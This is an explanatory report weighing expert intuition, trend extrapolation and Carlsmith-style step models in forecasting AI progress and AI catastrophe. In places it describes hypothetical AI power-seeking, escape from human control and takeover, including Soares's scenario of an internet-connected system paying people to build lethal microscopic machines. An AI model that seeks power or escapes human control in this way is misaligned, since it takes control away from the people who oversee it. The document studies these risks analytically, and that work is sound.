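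He is right that the training process isn't trying to defeat its designers, and this removes the main reason partial defenses fail in computer security. But his 99% is less reassuring than it sounds. If developers used the method to train 100 powerful systems, and each had an independent 1% chance of ending up with bad values, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. This calculation doesn't settle whether one failure among 99 well-behaved systems would be a catastrophe.

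Arbital answers this sort of objection by arguing that AI safety deals with systems that may become smarter than their designers and find unforeseen ways to reach a goal, so the adversary would be the trained system. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility does not make training good values adversarial now. The remaining disagreement is about how often training would produce such a system, which is the original dispute about AI risk. Experience in computer security can't settle that dispute, but it is a good reason to search hard for failures if there are other reasons to expect an adversary.

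Pope also gave an example of Yudkowsky misjudging how hard something was. In an argument about whether complicated training schemes could succeed quickly, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, had not worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within 24 hours. Others may have tried similar ideas and failed without publishing, so one case is weak evidence. Still, Pope argues persuasively that someone with good intuitions about the difficulty of alignment should first be good at judging difficulty in machine learning, which is easier because there are far more examples to learn from.

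### Intuitions on the reassuring side

Ngo also had intuitions that he had not fully explained. He told Yudkowsky that his default intuition was that an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals in the real world. He also had a "fairly strong" expectation that a system would not come to model itself by accident, and was not sure how to argue for it except by examining Yudkowsky's views. Ngo did not ask anyone to rely on these intuitions, but they supported his relative optimism just as Yudkowsky's intuitions supported his alarm.

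*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asks for trust more directly. It begins by warning readers not to mistake Yudkowsky's writing talent for technical knowledge. Its author then claims the depth and breadth to judge the matter, after long study of neuroscience, deep learning and graphics programming. That background is a reason to read the essay's technical arguments carefully, but it provides no feedback on whether advanced AI would be safe. Yudkowsky's critics would quickly raise the same objection if he cited his own reading in this way.

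Pope is even more confident. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of him, reports that he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He reasons that experience has not borne out the worst scenarios and that many arguments people made before capable AI existed turned out to be wrong. Failed arguments are a good reason to put less trust in the people who made them. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because the systems people had used so far were too limited to cause one.

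*Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) also uses the image of perpetual motion. It imagines the car makers of a century ago all investing in a car that needs no fuel, suggests that the billions now going into superintelligence may be the modern equivalent, and uses the second law of thermodynamics to explain why. Yudkowsky applies the image to other people's plans for safe AI, whereas this paper applies it to plans to build superintelligence at all. Both writers think they recognize a familiar kind of mistake, and they could both be right or both be wrong. The resemblance does not support either view until someone states the law that the plans would break and shows that it applies.

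Some people follow an argument that AI is dangerous, can't find the mistake in it, and still feel that the conclusion must be wrong. This can be reasonable. Most people who see a proof that 1 = 2 are sure that it contains an error, and they are right to be, because they know arithmetic well. Nobody has that familiarity with machines more capable than people. The feeling is a good reason to look again for the faulty step, but not to reject the argument without finding an error.

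### How these claims compare with the clinicians'

| | Clinicians in the comparisons | People with strong intuitions about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Sincere, where anyone recorded it | Sincere, and often very strong |
| Agreement among peers | Sometimes poor | Poor, even after long discussion |
| Similar cases seen | Often many | None |
| Feedback on the question | Possible, but often late or missing | None |
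| Agreement once led through the reasoning | Rarely tested | Partial |

People who judge AI risk have fewer similar cases to learn from and less feedback than the clinicians had, and the clinicians still usually did no better than a formula. This comparison weakens the case for trusting anyone whose confidence comes from a sense of what usually happens. Yudkowsky would say that his confidence comes from understanding. If so, the last row of the table matters most, because people who come to share his understanding should also come to share his confidence.

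In November 2021, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the arguments in his newsletter and added his own opinion. He was in "violent agreement" that the frightening thing is reasoning that selects actions for their consequences, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build systems that reason this way. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, for three reasons. Imperfect safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough to help remove the danger, developers might give such systems good enough goals without much special effort, and people might agree not to do the riskiest things.

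Shah had therefore accepted much of what Yudkowsky had found so hard to teach, but he was not nearly as alarmed. They still disagreed about how well safeguards would hold, what goals training would produce and how far people would cooperate. Both could state their views on these questions, so the disagreement was not due to an insight that only one of them had.

Yudkowsky thought such optimism arose because optimists describe AI so abstractly that they can picture different systems at different moments. When asked how powerful an AI that "just helps humans" would be, they imagine it handing over designs for tiny self-building factories, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. This is a good challenge, and using it takes no special insight. An optimist can respond by describing one system in detail and explaining both what it could do and why it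 would be safe. Alarmed people can take the same test by describing how a particular system would escape control and what would have failed to stop it.

### Whom to defer to

Thomas Larsen, who writes about AI forecasting, has more recently set out when it makes sense to accept someone's conclusion without being able to check it. He was arguing that people should give almost no weight to the views on AI risk of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. He looks for four things:

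- a visibly good record on that very subject, since people are often right about their own field and badly wrong elsewhere;
- strong selection for being right about it, as in mathematics, where others can verify the work;
- a habit of making clear, correct arguments that regularly change the listener's mind;
- much greater intelligence than the listener's, together with honesty.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on all of these, because they have underestimated AI progress, their skill in geopolitics has not transferred, and those he has spoken to did not know much about AI. A former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, agreed. This person had often questioned skilled forecasters about AI risk and found that they were almost entirely unaware of the arguments and had little interest in them. Shah's disagreement is different, because Shah knew the arguments well.

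The alarmed researchers do nearly as badly on these criteria. Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe. The field also hasn't selected people for being right about it, because it can't yet verify their conclusions. Larsen says he is not very inclined to defer to philosophers or sociologists, whose work is harder to verify than a mathematician's. Intelligence doesn't settle the question either, because there are brilliant people on both sides, and Larsen admits that many of the cleverest people a few centuries ago were superstitious.

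If a researcher's arguments about AI keep proving correct when a listener checks them, the listener has some reason to trust the ones that are too hard to check. That trust should mostly be limited to questions similar to those the listener has checked. Someone who is reliably right about how training works deserves trust on the next question about training, but much less on whether humanity would survive advanced AI.

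One critic objected that deferring to people who reason well about AI is circular, because people use their own views to decide who reasons well. Larsen replied that recognizing correct arguments is a legitimate reason to defer, even though it relies on one's own judgment. He is right that this reliance can't be avoided entirely, but it means each side will tend to find its own experts most persuasive. The critic also pointed out that people who conclude there is no clear expert often trust their own instincts more. This is harder to answer, because a listener who rejects the experts' intuitions for lack of feedback has no better feedback on their own intuitions.

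### How much an alarm should count

One person's unexplained alarm about AI should raise a listener's estimate of the risk only a little, though many people report such alarm. Suppose people with a certain background would report a strong sense of danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. One such report multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. A listener who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 4 to 27, or about 13%.

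People with this background would usually feel alarmed whether or not the danger were real, so a report of calm from one of them is more informative than a report of alarm. If 40% of them would report calm when the danger is not real and 20% when it is, one such report would lower the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 5%. These rates are invented, but they show why people who disagree with their own group can be worth listening to.

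Many alarmed reports might seem to add up to strong evidence. They would if each person had reached the feeling independently, since every report would then multiply the odds by 4/3 again. But AI safety researchers have often read the same essays, talked to the same people and learned from one another. Suppose there is a chance *c* that all *n* reports come from one common source, so that they stand or fall together, and otherwise they are independent. If all *n* people are alarmed, the odds should be multiplied by

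(0.8*c* + (1 − *c*) · 0.8ⁿ) / (0.6*c* + (1 − *c*) · 0.6ⁿ).

Even a 20% chance of a common source makes a great difference to someone who starts at 10%.

| Number of people, all alarmed | If independent | With a 20% chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 32% | 20% |
| 10 | 66% | 18% |
| 20 | 97% | 14% |

Beyond a certain point, each additional report of alarm in a unanimous group weakens the case that the danger is real. Even if it were real, twenty independent people would all be alarmed only about 1% of the time. When all twenty do agree, their alarm more likely has a common source, and together they provide about as much evidence as one person. The effect would be less extreme in real groups, which are rarely unanimous and whose members are rarely either fully independent or copies of one another.

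Selection further weakens these reports as evidence. If people join AI safety because they are already alarmed, almost everyone in the field will report alarm whether or not the danger is real. If 95% would report alarm when the danger is real and 90% when it is not, one report raises a 10% probability of danger only to about 10.5%. The calm of engineers who chose to build AI because they never found the danger believable should count for just as little.

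A report is stronger evidence when it comes from someone whose background would have led them to expect the opposite. Suppose that engineers who began unworried would become alarmed 30% of the time if the danger were real and 15% of the time if it were not. One such engineer's report of alarm would raise a 10% probability of danger to about 18%, a larger increase than the twenty alarmed colleagues produced. A report from a researcher who began alarmed and became calmer after studying the arguments closely would deserve the same extra weight.

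## Simple trend rules against expert forecasts of AI progress

Researchers can check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do within months or years, so they could run Meehl's comparison in this part of the dispute. They have already collected much of what they would need.

### Extending a line

AI progress is usually forecast with a *trend rule*, which fits a line to past results and extends it. Organisations such as Epoch AI and METR, which track what AI systems can do, apply trend rules to computing power and to scores on *benchmarks*, the standard tests for AI systems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters should be more confident when several independent trends point the same way. Trend rules are mechanical and assume that past trends will continue, so they cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

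METR's best-known series is the *time horizon* of AI systems on software tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task and reports the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. It also reports the shorter length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time. These horizons have tended to grow by a constant factor each year, so the trend rule fits a straight line to their logarithms. If the horizon is *h*₀ now and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it will be

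*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*).

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, gave an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November, had the longest 50% horizon on record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend over the 13 months from the model's release to the end of 2026 gives 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. Cotra suspected that the recent trend was faster and made 24 hours her median forecast, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40.

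Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months, and with that figure the same rule gives about 66 hours. Two people with the same data can therefore get forecasts that differ by a factor of more than three, only because they start the trend line in different years.

In February, Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. The slow version of the rule implied a February record of about 6 hours, and the fast version about 8 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the new measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was consistent with both versions. Cotra still decided that her forecast was much too low, partly because the model could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could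 still measure them. By May, METR had estimated the horizon of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. That was close to the slow rule's forecast for December, so Cotra was right to abandon it.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned skilled forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. MATH uses problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU uses exam questions from many subjects, and the other two test image and video recognition.

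When the forecasts were made, the best system scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022, and many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A model from Google scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected that level until around 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the best score was 68%. Progress fell short of their forecasts only on a test of image recognition with deliberately altered images.

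Steinhardt admitted that he would have predicted slower progress than the forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine learning researchers would have predicted even slower progress. He revised this view of the experts a year later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), where he scored the next round of forecasts against those of other groups and found that the experts had done fairly well.

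A simple trend rule would not have done better than the forecasters, though these results are often presented as a victory for trends over people. The best MMLU score was about 44% in 2020 and still about 44% when the contest began, so a line through those points would have been flat and missed by 24 percentage points, while the forecasters missed by 11. MATH was so new that it had no past scores to extend.

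### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The participants disagreed about the danger of AI as well as the pace of its progress. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organisers then merged the two kinds of group and asked everyone to forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030.

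The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, reports that in its forecasting tournament the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

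Because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked for decades, the Institute also measured how well people predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have understood the range of opinion better than others, but the group could be wrong, so this is poor evidence that the lower estimates were correct.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later did.

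| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were much further off. The four misses are closer to one miss than four, because the same general advance in language models lay behind all of them. Someone who underestimated that advance would have got all four forecasts wrong.

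The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

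Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

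This is the closest result to Meehl's in the study of AI risk, and simple rules again outperformed people. But it is weak evidence about AI progress specifically. The Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. A rule of no change would have done very badly on MATH. In its summary, the Institute does not give a separate result for the AI questions or say whether it chose its trend rule before it knew the outcomes.

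### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys have done better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, about where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
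|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

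The forecasters who explained their Cybench answers had often ignored the trend and argued that the test looked hard. A trend rule might have helped them there. It would not have helped with revenue, because many had already assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold in a year. The starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

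The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys to track the AI forecasts of superforecasters, the public and a standing panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early, as the Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

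The panel's forecast of METR's time horizons is a cleaner test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year to go, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

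The experts' figure is almost exactly what the slow trend rule gives. The year ended about 8.4 months after the survey's launch, so a doubling time of 7 months gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives 7.9 hours. The record holder must have come out before the survey opened, so counting from its release date would raise both results a little. The experts and the slow rule were both wrong, and the fast rule may turn out to be closest.

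The same panel forecast when a system would first have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The slow rule reaches eight hours in September 2027, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Combined with the forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the experts' date implies that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to roughly three years, although medians from separate questions need not fit together. There could be good reasons to expect such a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. But an expert who expects it is overruling the trend, and experts who overrule rules have a poor record in other fields.

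The panel was also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters' results from 2024. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Institute announced that AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score is two years old and that adjusting for this becomes less reliable each month. In a live contest that summer, ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be chance, according to *FutureEval Summer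 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). AI systems have about drawn level with skilled forecasters but have not yet beaten them, though even the superforecasters' date of 2028 now looks late.

### Where trend rules break down

The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of starting year. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best score rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. A straight line through those two scores reaches 7.5% in 2026, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

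Percentages behave like this because they have a floor and a ceiling. Improvement barely shows while a test is far too hard, and stops showing once systems answer almost everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) works around this by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale of capability, so that harder tests can measure progress when easier ones no longer can. The best systems had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on that scale, and extending that trend gives a gain of 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and warns that progress could accelerate if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

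Flaws in a test can also stop a trend early. The 2025 forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that AI systems often failed, just over a quarter of the benchmark. It found that at least 59% of these, or about a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have predicted the systems' abilities correctly but missed the score because of flaws in the test.

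METR's series has no ceiling in principle, but METR has few tasks long enough to test the best systems. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra's forecast of 100 hours by the end of 2026 could therefore come true without showing up in the data. The slope has been unstable even below 16 hours. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the doubling time was about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

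The best-known attempt to go beyond a straight-line forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and their abilities surge within a few years. Its authors later graded the scenario against events and found that progress had been slower than it predicted. This counts against one prediction of how the trend would bend, but much less against trend rules, because the authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its first graph.

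Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland now work with an explicit model built on METR's data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a small change after that. The two still disagree about the date. After going through the differences in their settings for the model, Lifland guessed that the largest of the remaining reasons was a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding was heading (AI Futures Project). So two forecasters using the same equations still adjust the result by tacit judgment.

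Expert forecasts made without a fixed rule have also reversed direction. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, because progress had disappointed. A few months later, as Redwood's later post explains, several new models in a row exceeded expectations. Such revisions can be reasonable, but a reader who adopted the latest expert view each time would have lowered their estimate and then raised it again.

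### The comparison that is still missing

Apparently nobody has published a study that fixed a trend rule for AI progress in advance and then scored it against experts on the same questions. The 2022 tournament comes closest, but it has the gaps described above. Survey forecasts have been scored against outcomes, but the trend-rule figures in this report were calculated after some of those outcomes were public, when it was possible to pick a doubling time that beat the experts.

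A fair test would take little work. Before each survey of the expert panel, the Institute could publish two or three rules, each with its starting year and scale, and apply them to every question that has a past series. One person could calculate the rules' forecasts in an afternoon, and the Institute already collects everyone else's. It would help to include questions with no past series, such as those about a new benchmark, and record that the rules can't forecast them. On the evidence so far, a trend rule would probably beat the average individual forecaster but would be less certain to beat the median of a good panel.

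### Why good capability forecasts say little about catastrophe

The Institute sorted the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So even if someone compared trend rules with expert forecasts and found a clear winner, trusting the more accurate forecasters might not favor either high or low estimates of the larger danger.

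This null result is weaker than it may seem. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about .15 to be significant, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which pushes the observed correlation toward zero. On the few questions about AI, the specialists, the more worried group, gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Worried people can fairly cite this, since an expert who underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate the danger. But anyone who followed the field closely could have done better on MATH, regardless of their views on extinction.

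The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Three quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI that can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores would be rated equally accurate even if they disagreed completely about whether a system with those scores, or much higher ones, would escape control.

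Estimates of catastrophe depend partly on capability forecasts. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked its panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)). As a rough illustration, suppose these are the only two possibilities and *r* is the probability of rapid progress. The overall chance is then 2% + 8% × *r*. Someone who sees the latest time horizons and raises *r* from 20% to 60% should move from 3.6% to 6.8%. Within a few years the trend can resolve much of the uncertainty about *r*, but it has no bearing on the 2% or the 10%, which are both judgments that nobody has scored.

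People differ enormously on those judgments. In a later project, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked jointly to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

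More of the 2022 tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he does affirm it, the superforecasters will have made another large error about the speed of AI, and their low estimates of the danger should be reconsidered, though it would still be unclear whether people can keep control of such a system.

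## Explicit models of AI catastrophe built from judged probabilities

Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate when predicting whether people could keep control of a very capable AI system. They can still write a rule for that question by splitting it into steps, judging the probability of each step, and multiplying the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known rule of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for them. He estimates the probability that such systems cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future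 could be worth. He divides the question into steps and gives each a conditional probability, which assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In 2023 a group of superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment gave their own conditional probabilities for the same steps.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
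| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
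| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith went no higher than 65% on the fourth step partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He gave the fifth step 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from the end of human control.

By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Setting the probability of the first step to 100% would raise the product only to 7.9%, so faster AI progress alone would hardly explain the increase.

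This method mechanically combines clinical inputs, as Einhorn's formula did with the pathologists' ratings, but Carlsmith's rule comes from probability theory, not past outcomes. If every figure is conditional on the steps before it, the product is exactly the probability that all six happen. Any error therefore comes from the judged figures or from leaving out catastrophes that could happen without all six steps, and no outcome yet exists that would reveal it. The first two steps may be settled within years, but their outcomes provide little evidence about the other four.

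Formulas beat experts at hiring and diagnosis largely because they treated hundreds of cases alike. Less of that advantage carries over to forecasting a single future. A formula for combining judged probabilities makes a person's overall estimate consistent with their estimates of the parts, and it treats everyone's figures the same way, but the figures themselves can still vary. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are on his mind. Averaging his answers from several days, or several people's answers, would cancel some of this variation, as averaging did for Goldberg's psychologists.

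### Small changes, multiplied

If six steps each have a probability of 90%, their product is 53%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 70% each it is 12%. Few people can say whether an unprecedented event is 70% or 80% likely, yet using 80% instead of 70% for every step more than doubles the result. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for his own steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

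In the essay contest entry *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates builds this uncertainty into the calculation and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates thinks averages mislead because the uncertainty in such figures can span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The claim that the risk is very probably tiny may be true and still be a poor guide to action. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and 10% sure that it is 50%. The chance of catastrophe they should act on is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. For an event that can happen only once, the average is the right number to use even when most of the possibilities lie far below it.

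### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that long chains of steps push estimates down, and calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at about 2%. Trump won it. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the three errors that Yudkowsky thinks are usually at work:

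- People multiply the probabilities the steps seem to have today, when each should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Even those who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough about a merely imagined event.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same end.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

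An invented example illustrates the size of the first error. Suppose the developers of AI are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each of six steps towards disaster is 90% likely if they are careless and 50% likely if they are careful. Someone who doesn't know which they are would judge each step, considered alone, 70% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 12%. The true chance is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27%. Someone who fully accounted for the first five steps having happened would be nearly certain that the developers were careless, and would give the sixth step 88%.

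Carlsmith raised much the same worries about his own method. He added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his steps, and he rewrote the argument with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he had adjusted the figures to match across versions and was by then used to thinking in six steps.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the estimate far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the same three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both men used the same short chain, so its length can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Replacing only Carlsmith's first figure with Soares's raises Carlsmith's answer to 6%, replacing only the second raises it to 12%, and replacing only the third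 raises it to 22%. Their largest disagreement is therefore over whether power-seeking systems, once deployed, would take control from humanity.

Soares believes AI systems could cause a catastrophe because he expects sufficiently good thinking to be enough. In his view, a system with an internet connection could pay people to make parts for microscopic machines that would kill everyone at once. He also expects such abilities to arrive abruptly, since a design that is 90% right does not give 90% of the effect. Carlsmith doubted this, noting that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and that it took years for one to cross the Atlantic. He was more impressed by Soares's remark that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot. Working through the steps did not settle their disagreement, but it led them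 to a narrower question, on which the history of technology and of AI offers some evidence.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about the last three steps, which they put at 0.5% together and he put at 25%. They thought the first three steps together were twice as likely as he did, 42% against 21%. They were more inclined than he was to expect that dangerous systems would be tempting to deploy, but far more confident that people would stop the damage. Part of the gap is ethical, since the sixth step is about how bad it would be for AI systems to run the world, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much in judging that.

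### All must happen, or any may happen

Soares also argues for reversing the chain, so that humanity survives only if several things all go right, such as solving the technical problem and getting every developer to use the solution. If there are six such requirements and each is 90% likely to be met, the chance of survival is 53% and the chance of catastrophe 47%. At 70% each, the chance of catastrophe is 88%, compared with 12% when the six 70% steps were requirements for catastrophe.

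A list of ways in which things could go wrong has a similar effect. If any of ten independent routes is enough for disaster and each is 5% likely, disaster is about 40% likely. Here people's reluctance to give extreme figures inflates the answer, because someone unwilling to write 0.1% will write 5%. The choice between the two forms is itself a judgment, since people who find catastrophe implausible from the start will naturally ask what would all have to happen for it to occur, while people who think it likely will ask what could prevent it.

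Writing out both chains, one to catastrophe and one to survival, exposes some of this. Each gives only a lower bound on the probability of its outcome, which could happen without every step listed. A forecaster who gets 12% from each has accounted for 24% of the probability and must still explain the other 76%. Someone who writes only one chain can easily overlook the remainder.

### Does breaking a question into parts help?

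Kaufman defends the method, which he had used to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing a body in the hope of later revival, would work for him. Yudkowsky had called the result ridiculous. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, and that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He conceded that an earlier version had so many "other" categories that it gave a 75% chance of failure for other reasons, which he then corrected.

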